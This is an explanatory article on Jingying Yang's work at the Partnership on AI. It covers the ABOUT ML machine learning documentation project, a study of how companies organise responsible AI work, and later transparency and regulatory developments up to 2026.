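# Jingying Yang: career and work on AI transparency at the Partnership on AI

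## Jingying Yang's career and position at the Partnership on AI

Jingying Yang was a program lead at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a San Francisco nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups to develop shared practices for artificial intelligence. She led ABOUT ML, PAI's project on documenting machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. She also co-wrote a study of responsible AI work inside companies and, with 58 other people, a 2020 report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check.

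The work matters because the builders of a machine learning system know things about it that almost nobody else does: which data it learned from, what they meant it for, where it tends to fail. Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, put some of the trouble that such systems cause down to a simple lack of communication. If the builders leave these details unsaid, people can misuse a system without knowing it or misread its results, and outsiders have little to go on when they want to hold the builders to account. (Deborah Raji, the paper's other author, was a colleague at PAI.)

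### Earlier career

Almost everything public about Yang's earlier career comes from a short speaker biography for her talk *ML system documentation for transparency and responsible AI development*, given at a workshop on AI for social good at NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference. Before becoming a program lead on PAI's research team, she worked in Product Operations at the ride-hailing company Lyft, on health care policy for the state of Massachusetts, and in management consulting at Bain & Company. The biography lists the jobs in that order. Such biographies usually put the latest job first, so it is reasonable to infer that she worked at Bain first and Lyft last, but there are no dates to confirm this or to show how long she stayed in each job. None of the three jobs was in machine learning research, and her papers from PAI are also more about organisations and procedures than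 algorithms.

No reliable public source gives her education, the date she joined PAI or the posts she held afterwards. Publication databases mix her papers with those of other people of the same name. The dblp entry for *Jingying Yang*, for example, lists her PAI papers alongside work on liver cancer images and electric vehicle charging. A PAI affiliation printed on a paper is the safe way to tell whether it is hers.

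### What the Partnership on AI is

Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). They set it up to develop and share best practices, improve public understanding of AI, offer an open place for discussion, and encourage uses of AI that benefit society. Other companies, including Sony and SAP, joined later, as did organisations with quite different interests, such as Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and UNICEF. PAI had nearly 100 partner organisations when it named Rebecca Finlay as chief executive in October 2021. It now has more than 100, in 17 countries, according to RAI UK's short biography, *Rebecca Finlay*.

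McGregor took part in the Partnership on AI (PAI) on behalf of the XPRIZE Foundation, one of its nonprofit partners. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), McGregor wrote that technology companies fund PAI but share its board with civil society organisations. The board members listed on PAI's *Meet the Team* page from 2021 fit that description fairly well. Seven of the 13 came from companies, one from each of PAI's seven founders. The other six came from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, Harvard and PAI itself.

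McGregor thought that this mixed membership made it hard for PAI to tell anyone what to do. In 2018 Google released a dataset and a competition meant to reduce bias in computer vision, the branch of AI that classifies images. A PAI working group briefly considered endorsing the competition but could not, because the members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. A civil liberties group that fears surveillance may well consider a more accurate face classifier worse than a poor one. McGregor called such debates PAI's great weakness and also its greatest asset, since they force people with opposing views to look for common ground bit by bit.

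Yang (2019) gave a more hopeful account of PAI's purpose in *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom*. She argued that developing good practices in a field as unsettled as AI ethics takes time and money, often with no blueprint or clear definition of success, and that this can be an unreasonable burden for a single organisation. If organisations pool their knowledge, they can develop the practices once for everyone to use, and if enough organisations adopt them, the practices eventually become industry norms. In her view, PAI existed so that experts from industry, academia and nonprofits, sometimes from competing organisations, could do this work together.

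The argument is right that sharing the work makes it cheaper. Sharing helps less when members want different things, as in McGregor's example, where PAI could hope at most for a practice that both sides could accept for different reasons. Documentation is a fairly good candidate. A company can value a written record of a system because it helps teams work together, and a campaigning group can value the same record because it gives an auditor somewhere to start.

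### The work of a program lead

According to the NeurIPS biography, Yang led a portfolio of projects at PAI on safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, including ABOUT ML. The projects were "multistakeholder", a term for setting practices jointly with companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected.

Given how PAI worked, a program lead could hardly issue rules, and much of the job must have consisted of getting people to agree. Two PAI job notices support this. Partnership on AI's *PAI Program Lead* advertised a similar full-time post on the fairness team, starting in August or September 2020, that involved working with partner organisations, policymakers, outside experts, affected communities and PAI's own staff. Partnership on AI's *PAI Program Initiative Fellowship* advertised for a fellow to devise and try out ways of bringing under-represented views into all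 of PAI's research and policy work. The fellow was to start in summer 2020 and report to the program lead for ABOUT ML, so the lead's post carried some responsibility for staff and some influence beyond that project. Because the notices describe positions rather than Yang herself, they are only indirect evidence of how she spent her time.

There is better evidence that her work extended beyond documentation. In the paper quoted above, McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, a searchable public collection of cases in which AI systems caused real-world harm, and thanked "Jingying Yang and the ABOUT ML project" for sponsoring the work. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators have long recorded accidents and near misses in a shared database so that others can avoid repeating them. McGregor's version held more than 1,000 reports at the time, mostly press and academic articles, and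 grouped them by incident. One incident number, for example, covered 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Because PAI's members were divided, this database too was designed to offer no official interpretation of an incident, and partners can add their own classifications side by side.

The AI Incident Database now belongs to a separate organisation, which credits Yang and Christine Custis, who later headed ABOUT ML, with significant contributions to its early stages through their roles at PAI. Neither acknowledgement describes what she did. Sponsorship could mean money, staff time or a home for the project inside PAI, but it does show that she supported work PAI listed separately from ABOUT ML. Lyons and Horvitz, in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, counted the database among the achievements of PAI's programme on safety-critical AI.

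### The dates of her time at PAI

PAI had announced ABOUT ML by 1 May 2019, when AIhub reported the launch in *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) and said a first draft was due in July. The earliest dated record of Yang is the post on PAI's purpose, which she alone signed and PAI published on 12 September 2019. She wrote as "we" on behalf of the project and invited comments on the first draft, so she was certainly working on ABOUT ML for PAI by that day, but the post does not show when she started.

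A December 2019 paper by Raji and Yang lists a PAI affiliation and email address for both authors. The NeurIPS biography from the same month is more useful evidence because it gives her title, in the present tense. In January 2020 she helped give a tutorial at FAT*, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The tutorial's website, *How we organize shapes the work that we do*, also lists her as program lead at PAI. Her employer and position in the winter of 2019 to 2020 are therefore beyond reasonable doubt.

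The evidence after that is weaker. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists a PAI postal address and email for Yang. The paper is dated June, October and December 2020 and was published in a journal in 2021. Authors commonly list the affiliation they had when they did the research, even if they have since moved on, so the paper is good evidence that she did this work at PAI, but not that she was still there in December 2020, let alone in 2021. The same caution applies to McGregor's thanks in November 2020, since people thank a sponsor for help already given.

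Yang's departure can be dated more firmly, to late October 2021 at the latest. PAI's staff page from that year does not include her, and Sarah Villeneuve was by then program lead for both ABOUT ML and fairness, transparency and accountability. The page is undated, but it lists Rebecca Finlay as acting executive director, a role PAI says she held from February 2021 until she became chief executive in late October. PAI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, which describes the project as of mid-2021, also refers to Yang in the past tense, as "PAI's original Program Lead" for the work.

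Yang therefore held the post by December 2019 and had left the staff by late October 2021. She probably stayed until at least mid-2020, though this is inferred from her affiliation in the study with Rakova. All the evidence of her work as a program lead dates from the tenure of Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, who left on 31 January 2021.

### Transparency in principle and in practice

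ABOUT ML dealt with transparency, one of the four subjects in Yang's portfolio. In everyday terms, an organisation is transparent about an AI system when it makes information about how it built the system, what the system is for and where it fails available to those who need it. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* formally defines transparency more broadly, as all "efforts to increase explainability, interpretability or other acts of communication and disclosure". "Acts of communication and disclosure" could include nearly anything a developer might tell anyone, while explainability and interpretability both concern how far a person can understand why a system produced a given result.

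PAI chose such a broad meaning because Anna Jobin and colleagues, who surveyed AI ethics guidelines in 2019, had found that publications differed over what transparency is, why it is desirable, where it applies and how to achieve it. People also need different information about a model. Someone whose credit score comes from a model needs to know roughly what counted against them and how to challenge the score, while an engineer who wants to reuse the model needs to know about its training data and error rates. PAI concluded that each team would have to settle what transparency meant for its own product and organisation, so it offered guidance rather than a rigid list of requirements. However, this flexibility means a company can satisfy the definition by disclosing very little.

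By 2019 hardly anyone in the field was against transparency. Raji and Yang cited 50 statements of AI principles collected by the Linking AI Principles project, of which 47 (94%) explicitly named transparency. Two other surveys had put the share at 87% and 88%. These figures are counts of words in documents and do not measure what the organisations did. An organisation can easily endorse transparency when it can interpret the term in its own way.

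The statements mostly lacked a procedure for carrying out the principle of transparency. Raji and Yang based this point on earlier critics rather than on a count of the statements. Those critics, among them Brent Mittelstadt and a group around Jess Whittlestone, had argued that ethical principles achieve little until someone turns them into concrete steps. An engineer who reads that a system should be transparent still does not know what to write down, at what stage, or for whom. Different companies, and different teams within the same company, will answer these questions differently.

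According to Raji and Yang, outside auditors have trouble holding developers to account when there is no common idea of what a developer should have recorded, and this uncertainty can slow the responsible use of AI by organisations that want to follow their own principles. By 2019, researchers had published several templates for describing datasets and models, but these ran from one page to more than ten, and many covered only one kind of system or one part of it. A team that wanted to be transparent had to choose among them with little formal guidance and no agreement in the field about which worked best.

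## ABOUT ML: documenting machine learning systems

The idea for ABOUT ML came from PAI's partners. According to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*, Hanna Wallach and Meg Mitchell, researchers who had each helped write a documentation template, suggested around 2018 or 2019 that PAI take the work further. Francesca Rossi and Kush Varshney of IBM brought PAI a similar idea, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft saw a need for one programme to unite the templates. Yang's documented contribution was mainly to how PAI carried out the idea. As the first program lead, she worked out with other PAI staff how to involve everyone with a stake in the result.

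Partnership on AI's reference document also lists Yang as one of PAI's editors for the mid-2021 version, along with Deborah Raji, Alice Xiang and Christine Custis. The origin story names only Raji and Xiang as editors of the first draft, so Yang may have edited only later versions.

ABOUT ML is short for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles. A system's lifecycle runs from design and data collection through training and testing to use and maintenance. The 2019 paper by Raji and Yang is the fullest short account of the project's reasoning. It lists them as equal contributors, so it is impossible to tell which of them originated which arguments.

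### Why documentation

In the paper, Raji and Yang argue for documentation largely on the grounds that it is accessible, inexpensive and simple. Many technical methods for making a model fairer are complex and abstract, whereas a team can write down what it knows about a system as part of its existing work.

They also thought internal documents could help employees by showing them what their own part of a system is for, which would give them a chance to object on ethical grounds.

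The central distinction in ABOUT ML is between documentation as an artifact and documentation as a process. ABOUT ML compares the artifact, which is the finished document, to a nutrition label on food. The process is the steps people follow to produce the document. A team that has to describe a system's risks must first think about them, so the process can be useful even if few people read the result.

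In her January post *Bridging AI Principles to Practice with ABOUT ML*, Yang (2020) noted that engineers and product managers work to tight deadlines, and that their employers often do not reward them for working out how to apply ethical principles. She proposed asking the right question at the right time, such as whether users have consented to be in a dataset. If a team asks this before it collects any data, it can still arrange to obtain consent. After training and testing the model, it can still avoid misusing the data, but its options are different (and presumably more expensive, since it may have to discard data and train again).

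Yang wanted organisations to document every machine learning system they shipped. She planned two products to help them: a set of templates with a database of questions, and a guide to starting and expanding a documentation pilot. She also hoped the incentives and review procedures organisations built for documentation would later support their other work on AI ethics.

### The templates ABOUT ML set out to combine

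The existing templates covered different things in different forms, as these five examples from the paper's sources show.

| Template | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets (Gebru and colleagues) | A dataset | Ten or more pages of prose and graphs |
| Model cards (Mitchell and colleagues) | A trained model | One page of short statements |
| FactSheets (IBM researchers) | An AI service | A supplier's declaration |
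| Data statements (Bender and Friedman) | Language data | A written statement |
| Dataset Nutrition Label (Holland and colleagues) | A dataset | Symbols and charts |

A datasheet covers matters such as why someone created a dataset, how they collected it and who maintains it. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. The two answer different questions, and a team may well need both. (Raji was a co-author of the model cards paper, so she came to the project with experience of one of the templates.)

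Raji and Yang found three concerns common to the templates, despite their differences: where the training and test data came from, what risks arise at each stage, and what the developers intend the system to do. A written statement of intended use lets a team check later whether it has drifted from its original aim. Some researchers had also suggested that such a statement could give a developer legal grounds for restricting misuse by others.

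The paper was more critical of who had written the templates. Civil rights organisations and governments had often not been involved, and there was no record of what people affected by machine learning systems would want to read. Most of the company views came from large multinationals, whose procedures might not suit a firm with only a few engineers.

### How PAI planned to reach agreement

PAI modeled its procedure on the bodies that write internet standards, including the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They publish a draft, invite comments, revise it and repeat the cycle as the technology changes. Yang cited this model in her September 2019 post, along with a public forum that anyone could join. The first draft, Partnership on AI's *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*, set out the first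 cycle as follows:

1. PAI published version 0, a summary of existing research, and took public comments on it until 14 September 2019.
2. A steering committee of about 30 experts from partner organisations would meet on 28 September to consider the comments together.
3. The committee would approve changes by "rough consensus".
4. Between October and December, Diverse Voices panels would comment on the revised draft. Their comments would lead to the last edits before release.
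5. PAI would publish version 1 in early 2020 and open it to comments.

At the IETF, rough consensus means that a group can go ahead once it has properly considered an objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. This suited PAI because its members were divided, and any one partner could otherwise have blocked a draft. PAI's version differed slightly because its draft described the committee voting, which the IETF traditionally avoids.

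The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab developed Diverse Voices to get comments from people whom policymakers rarely consult. The panels came last, which made it harder for the experts to edit out the panelists' views. Partnership on AI later described three panels, with a total of 15 members if its descriptions are complete. One had a rideshare driver, a medical student and an office worker, who used machine learning at work or expected to. Another had five people on low incomes and two who worked with them. The third had five people involved in buying technology for public bodies or nonprofits. Such small panels can raise questions the experts missed, but they cannot show how common a concern is.

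The comparison with internet standards is weak because engineers will notice a faulty technical standard when two programs fail to exchange data, whereas a vague model card causes no comparable failure. PAI planned to test its recommendations in pilots instead. Its plan had eight phases, starting with a study of the research and current practice, continuing through pilots, and ending with making successful practices into industry norms. When Partnership on AI (2019) announced the project on 25 April 2019, it said a recommendation would become a best practice only with a large body of evidence behind it. Version 0 had no such evidence yet, and Partnership on AI left the version's chapter on evaluating best practices empty.

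### An invented example: a hiring model

Suppose a company is building a model to rank applications for call-centre jobs. This example is invented, but it shows how the artifact and the process differ. Under "intended use", the finished document might read:

> The model ranks applications for entry-level call-centre jobs in one country. Recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read first. They must not use it to reject anyone automatically or to fill other kinds of job.

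A recruiter now knows what the model is for, and an auditor can compare the company's practice with its stated intention.

The team has to make several decisions to write even these few lines, including what the ranking predicts. The company's records might contain managers' ratings of past employees and how long each one stayed. The ratings may reflect the managers' prejudices, while length of stay may count against people who left to care for a relative. Somebody has to choose between these measures or decide that neither is good enough.

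The ban on automatic rejection is even harder. Suppose the head of recruitment points out that the company gets 4,000 applications for 50 jobs, and that nobody will read the bottom half of the list. In practice, the ranking would reject those applicants. The team could require recruiters to read a random sample from the bottom, or admit that the model rejects people and test it to the higher standard this requires. Without the question about intended use, the team might have discovered the problem only after deploying the model.

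The team could also write that the model "supports better hiring decisions" without making any of these choices. A template cannot prevent this, so a reviewer has to send the form back. Yang's planned guide to the process therefore covered review procedures as well as the questions.

### The limits of the approach

Raji and Yang admitted that transparency has known limits as a way to create trust. They cited Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's argument that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to control it. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant could read the whole document and still have no way to challenge the result.

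Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and different systems need different documents. The field had no consolidated set of questions, no agreement on how much disclosure makes a system transparent, and no fair procedure for deciding who has a say. The paper called for more study of the institutional obstacles to documentation, a subject Yang studied with Rakova.

In response, the paper briefly presents ABOUT ML as a first step that at least brings competing organisations together, and leaves most of these problems to later drafts and pilots. This is a fair response to the lack of agreed questions, which further drafting might well fix. But it does little to answer Ananny and Crawford, because a better document does not give its readers more power.

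*About This Document and Version Numbering*, part of PAI's 2021 reference document, later partly addressed the problem of secrecy by putting the project's goals in order. Companies would first document systems for their own internal oversight, then negotiate with outsiders over what to publish, and finally adopt a common practice across the industry. A company can start this way without revealing any secrets, but it may stop after the first stage, before outsiders have gained anything.

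### The project after Yang

Christine Custis set out the next stage on 14 April 2021 in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Through Documentation*. She promised version 1 within months, then a "Playbook" of templates and guides, and then pilots. Two research fellows would study the obstacles to documentation and which page layouts suited different readers.

Custis also thanked Yang, Wallach, Mitchell, Jenn Wortman Vaughan, Timnit Gebru and Lassana Magassa as "instrumental in the foundations of the work". Partnership on AI (PAI) repeats the thanks on its project page, and both texts name Rossi, Varshney and Horvitz as key contributors. PAI credited Yang alongside the researchers behind datasheets and model cards, but did not distinguish her contribution from theirs.

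The project kept to its timetable in 2019 and then fell well behind.

| Step | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | July 2019 | July 2019 |
| Diverse Voices panels | October to December 2019 | Late 2019 |
| Version 1 | Early 2020 | Mid-2021 |
| First pilot | 2020, later moved to late 2021 | Results reported in 2022 |
| Playbook | From later in 2021 | A resources library, dated September 2021 |

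In these documents, PAI gave no reason for the delay. The pandemic and the change of program lead both happened during it, but blaming either would be a guess. In mid-2021 the project was still at about the second of its eight phases, understanding current practice.

Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* describes the first pilot, with an Irish startup whose product collects drug safety information from medical journals. The startup's staff had already followed ABOUT ML's guidance meticulously and written extensive documents, but they still had many questions about what they were documenting, why and for whom. PAI held workshops with them every two weeks and asked them to keep weekly diaries. The startup's technology chief later said that its documents had become more targeted and relevant. The pilot supports Raji and Yang's view that templates need a process around them,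 though the evidence is one company's account of itself.

PAI ran two more pilots, with the UN's humanitarian coordination office and the financial software company Intuit. Tanjaya (2024) compared all three pilots in *Documentation for Better Transparency*. Participants often said that keeping documents up to date was difficult, and one UN team member described information scattered across Google Drive, SharePoint, Slack and email. Participants rated the financial cost as low or very low but the time required as high, so the paper's term "inexpensive" seems right about money but too optimistic about working hours. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a research review, likewise concluded that practical challenges often keep organisations from getting the possible benefits.

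All three pilots focused on internal teams and product users, and Tanjaya noted that they did not explore regulators' needs in depth. They therefore tested PAI's first goal, internal oversight, much more than its second, accountability to outsiders. Three pilots also provide far less evidence than the large body PAI had asked for in 2019.

The White House cited the ABOUT ML reference document in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to *How Better AI Documentation Practices Foster Transparency in Organizations*, published by Partnership on AI (PAI). But the last phase of the plan, new industry norms, was still far off. In September 2024, PAI's *Transparency Through Documentation* described industry practice as inconsistent, incomplete and lacking standardization. By then PAI was turning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

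### Documentation in 2025 and 2026

An annual index scores companies on 100 indicators of how openly they document these models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. It also made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the fall, but part of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

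IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta and IBM were both founding partners of PAI, but Meta lost 29 points in a year, so PAI membership evidently does not determine how much a company discloses. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, although the templates Raji and Yang reviewed in 2019 shared a question about where the data came from. Companies that release their models for anyone to download are often secretive about data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of this kind and found that none included the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires.

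Meanwhile, documentation has become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act has imposed obligations on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Providers must document certain information for authorities or for businesses that build on their models, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Heaton, *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

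Much of this information goes to regulators and business customers, so a company can obey the law and still tell the public little. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warned that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. PAI reviewed 13 organisations and found more public information than ever about how people use AI, but little about how often it causes harm.

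A hiring model like the hypothetical one would fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Work on a common template continues in the United States. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft published in July for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes templates for both datasets and models. NIST took public comments on it until 16 September (CADE, *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, 2026). Earlier in the year, PAI had arranged a discussion between NIST and a committee of companies. One suggestion was to combine universal templates with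 "profiles" that adapt them to fields such as finance and health care (Partnership on AI, *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, 2026).

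## The study of responsible AI work inside companies

A documentation template only works if someone reads the completed form and can send it back if it is vague. Whether a company has such a person, and listens to them, depends on how it organises the work. In December 2019, Raji and Yang called for more study of these institutional obstacles. Yang co-wrote such a study with three others, and the interviews for it were almost finished by then.

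*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* appeared as a preprint in June 2020 and as a journal article in April 2021. Bogdana Rakova, the lead author, worked at the consulting firm Accenture and was also a research fellow at PAI. Her co-authors were Rumman Chowdhury, who led Accenture's work on responsible AI; Henriette Cramer, of the music streaming company Spotify; and Yang, of PAI. The four studied which features of an organisation help or hinder responsible AI work, meaning work inside the organisation to find and reduce the harms its AI systems may cause.

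### The interviews

Between July and December 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations on four continents. Twenty-one of them worked in the United States. The researchers began with people they could reach and then followed referrals, a method called snowball sampling. They wanted people whose work directly affected machine learning products, so they left out anyone who only did research. Six interviewees were product managers, four were engineers and four worked on policy. The rest worked in law, machine learning research, human resources, strategy, and marketing and sales.

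Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer worked from a prepared list of questions but could follow up on the answers. The questions covered who had started the effort, who was accountable for mistakes, and what the company's pay and review system was meant to reward compared with what it actually rewarded. Interviewees then described an ideal future and what their company would have to change or give up to reach it. The researchers recorded only 11 of the conversations and relied on written notes for the others. Because the questions were sensitive, they did not expect interviewees to tell them everything.

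The researchers gave each idea in the answers a short label, grouped similar labels into themes, and then grouped the themes into three clusters: common practices, less common practices that several people shared, and hopes for the future.

Of the 26 interviewees, 14 did this work alone. Eleven (42%) volunteered their time on top of their official job. Of the 15 with an official role in this work, eight had come from outside the company and seven had moved from other posts within it, most often in project management. Only seven of the 26 had started the work at their current organisation within the past year, so at least four of the volunteers had been doing it for longer, and volunteering was evidently not just a brief stage before a company created an official role.

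### Four questions every organisation has to answer

Rakova and colleagues arranged their findings around four questions, each with a common answer, an emerging one and a hoped-for one.

| Question | Common answer | Emerging answer | Hoped-for answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | When the press or regulators push us | Before problems become public | By anticipating risks |
| How do we measure success? | By performance, with poorly informed trade-offs | With company-wide measures for fairness work | By results that include effects on society |
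| Which internal structures do we rely on? | Nobody is clearly accountable | Support added to existing structures | Responsibility built into all product work |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Personal and team incentives conflict with the company's mission | Rigid incentives discourage people from raising problems | In line with the company's mission and values |

The last row shows that "emerging" means less common, but not always better. Raising an ethical problem can be harder at a company with overly rigid incentives than at one with no system at all. The table therefore does not show a series of stages that every company goes through.

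The three stages differ in when organisations act. Most interviewees said their organisations reacted to trouble, usually catastrophic press coverage. Colleagues often treated the subject as taboo or asked whose job it was. Some practitioners learned to use the fear of bad publicity. If they had no legal argument against a product, they asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about it. In several cases, a company set up a team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to go into use.

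Some organisations had begun to review systems for such problems in advance. Several teams often shared the task, and lawyers sometimes oversaw it. Even in these organisations, a lot depended on individual persistence. One participant took screenshots of a system's problematic results and shared them with influential colleagues to build support.

Interviewees hoped that the company would one day look for risks routinely. It would scrutinise its own models, and customers would assess the models again in the settings where they used them. One practitioner wondered whether the team should deal with customers who would not agree to this second assessment beforehand.

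The answers about measuring success partly explain why companies waited. Employers mostly judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to describe their work using standard measures such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave, none of which capture prevented harms. Some interviewees made a financial case for their work by arguing that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after. Others thought a misleading measure was a bigger threat than having none.

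Rakova and colleagues concluded that the common practices put the burden on individuals. Someone who cares about responsible AI has to do that work on top of their own job, redesign the organisation around it, and then persuade everyone else to accept the changes. This is consistent with the number of people working alone or as volunteers. It is also a problem for ABOUT ML, because a new template adds another task for people whose employers may not give them credit for the work they already do.

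### The FAT* tutorial

Yang and her co-authors presented their early findings in a tutorial at the FAT* conference in Barcelona on 27 January 2020. Partnership on AI's _Join The Partnership at FAT* 2020_ described the tutorial as "led by Jingying Yang" and researchers at Accenture. The conference's own listing, ACM FAccT's *Hands-on Tutorials*, names Rakova, Yang and Chowdhury as presenters without identifying a leader. Yang is listed last on the published abstract, _Assessing the intersection of organizational structure and FAT* efforts within industry_ (Rakova, Chowdhury and Yang, 2020). PAI had an obvious reason to put its own program lead first, so it is safest to say that she led the session jointly with the others.

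The tutorial's website, *How we organize shapes the work that we do*, compares AI with aviation, where the pilot, the air traffic controllers and the engine manufacturer share responsibility for a flight. The website also describes the "go-team" of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US body that investigates transport accidents. The team is a rotating group of eight to 12 experts in fields from engineering and forensics to social science and media relations. Its findings go to the industry and the government, which can use them to improve things such as air traffic control. The board has already investigated a fatal crash of a self-driving vehicle and produced a report of more than 400 pages.

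The comparison is useful for thinking about shared responsibility because it shifts attention from the person who made the last mistake to the organisation that failed to catch it. It is less useful for understanding how an investigation begins. Everyone can see that a plane has crashed, but a hiring model can rank some applicants unfairly without any visible sign, and the applicants may never learn that a model was involved. Somebody inside the company usually has to notice the problem first, and the interviews suggest that this person was often a volunteer.

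### The workshop and its recommendations

The journal article also describes a workshop at an unnamed conference, almost certainly the FAT* tutorial. Rakova and colleagues call it an interactive tutorial at a large machine learning conference, and both the workshop and the FAT* tutorial began with the interview findings before moving to group work. Rakova (2021), writing about the study in *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity*, said that the workshop used the "Two Loops" model, in which people build a new system while the old one declines. The tutorial's website also uses this model.

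Participants formed 13 groups of four to six, so between 52 and 78 people took part. Each group received a description of an imaginary AI company with the common practices from the interviews. The group worked out on a whiteboard which practices might help, how they were connected, and which connections the company could strengthen. If this was the tutorial, the groups had about 45 minutes, because the programme of ACM FAT* (2020) gave the session 90 minutes and the presentation took up the first half.

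The boldest recommendation was a power to veto AI systems. Several groups said that a company should ask whether to build a system at all before asking how to make it fair, and that work must stop if the answer is no. They wanted people at many levels to have this power, including employees with whistleblower protection, internal oversight committees, investors and board members, and they said nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop.

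This addresses a gap, since a reviewer who can only advise is easy to ignore. But whistleblower protection lets an employee speak up without being punished, which is much less power than being able to stop a product. And if many people hold a veto that nobody can overrule, any one of them can block a system that all the others consider safe. PAI had adopted rough consensus for ABOUT ML to avoid this kind of deadlock. A company might more readily accept a veto held by a committee that publishes its reasons, but it would also find that veto easier to control, by choosing the committee's members.

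The groups also recommended combining internal and external pressure. Employees have better access to information, while outsiders can form coalitions and push harder because they do not risk their jobs. Outside audits are one form of external pressure. The groups wanted better communication between employees and leaders, and between companies and the people their products affect. One group proposed a regular town hall where employees could help shape the company's values.

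The last recommendation was a warning that these measures depend on each other. For example, employees will not speak frankly at a town hall if they fear retaliation. A company that adopts only the cheapest measure may therefore gain little from it.

Rakova and colleagues offered all this as a starting point for experiments and did not test any of it in a real company. They also wrote an article for managers, *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice* (2020), in *MIT Sloan Management Review*.

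The risks for employees soon became more visible. By the time a journal accepted the paper in December 2020, several interviewees had left their organisations, according to Rakova's post, and some had described stress related to the work. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid controversy over the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru.

### How far the findings reach

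A sample of 26 people is normal for this kind of research. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that the interview studies averaged 27 participants. A sample of this size can show that a practice exists and how people experience it, but not how common it is across the industry. The finding that 14 of the 26 worked alone therefore doesn't show that half of all responsible AI staff did.

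How the authors found interviewees matters more than how many they found. Referrals tend to lead to people who know each other and see things similarly. Three of the four authors worked for companies, which probably helped them get frank answers, but everyone they interviewed was already doing responsible AI work. Executives who had turned down a proposal, or engineers who found the reviews useless, might have explained the same events differently. Because 21 of the 26 interviewees were in the United States, the study also provides little evidence about countries where the law or relations between employers and staff differ.

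The workshop has a similar weakness, as the authors called its participants highly self-selected. People who choose to attend a session on how organisations hold back fairness work are likely to agree that they do. The recommendations are therefore informed suggestions from sympathetic people. The interviews are better evidence, at least for what the work was like in 2019.

### What has changed since

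Responsible AI work has become much more of a profession. Deng and colleagues reviewed research published up to August 2025. PAI thanked two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, for their part in ABOUT ML. Early studies mostly described individual advocates who improvised. Some developers came across bias by chance, or started checking for it after a casual conversation at work. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs, such as responsible AI engineers and AI ethics specialists, and established procedures for testing whether a system treats groups of people differently.

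Documentation has changed in the same direction. Between 2018 and 2022, many studies found that companies kept no records for responsible AI purposes, partly because nobody had a reason to write them. More recently, some employers have included good documentation in practitioners' formal performance targets. This is close to what interviewees wanted in 2019, when they asked for responsible AI to count in performance reviews and product targets.

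Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change could come from who took part. Emmanuelle Vaast's 2025 study, which Deng and colleagues describe, avoids that problem because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These interviews were separate from the 26 that Rakova and colleagues finished in 2019. Whatever their own experience of the work, the practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but weaker evidence of what the practitioners' companies do.

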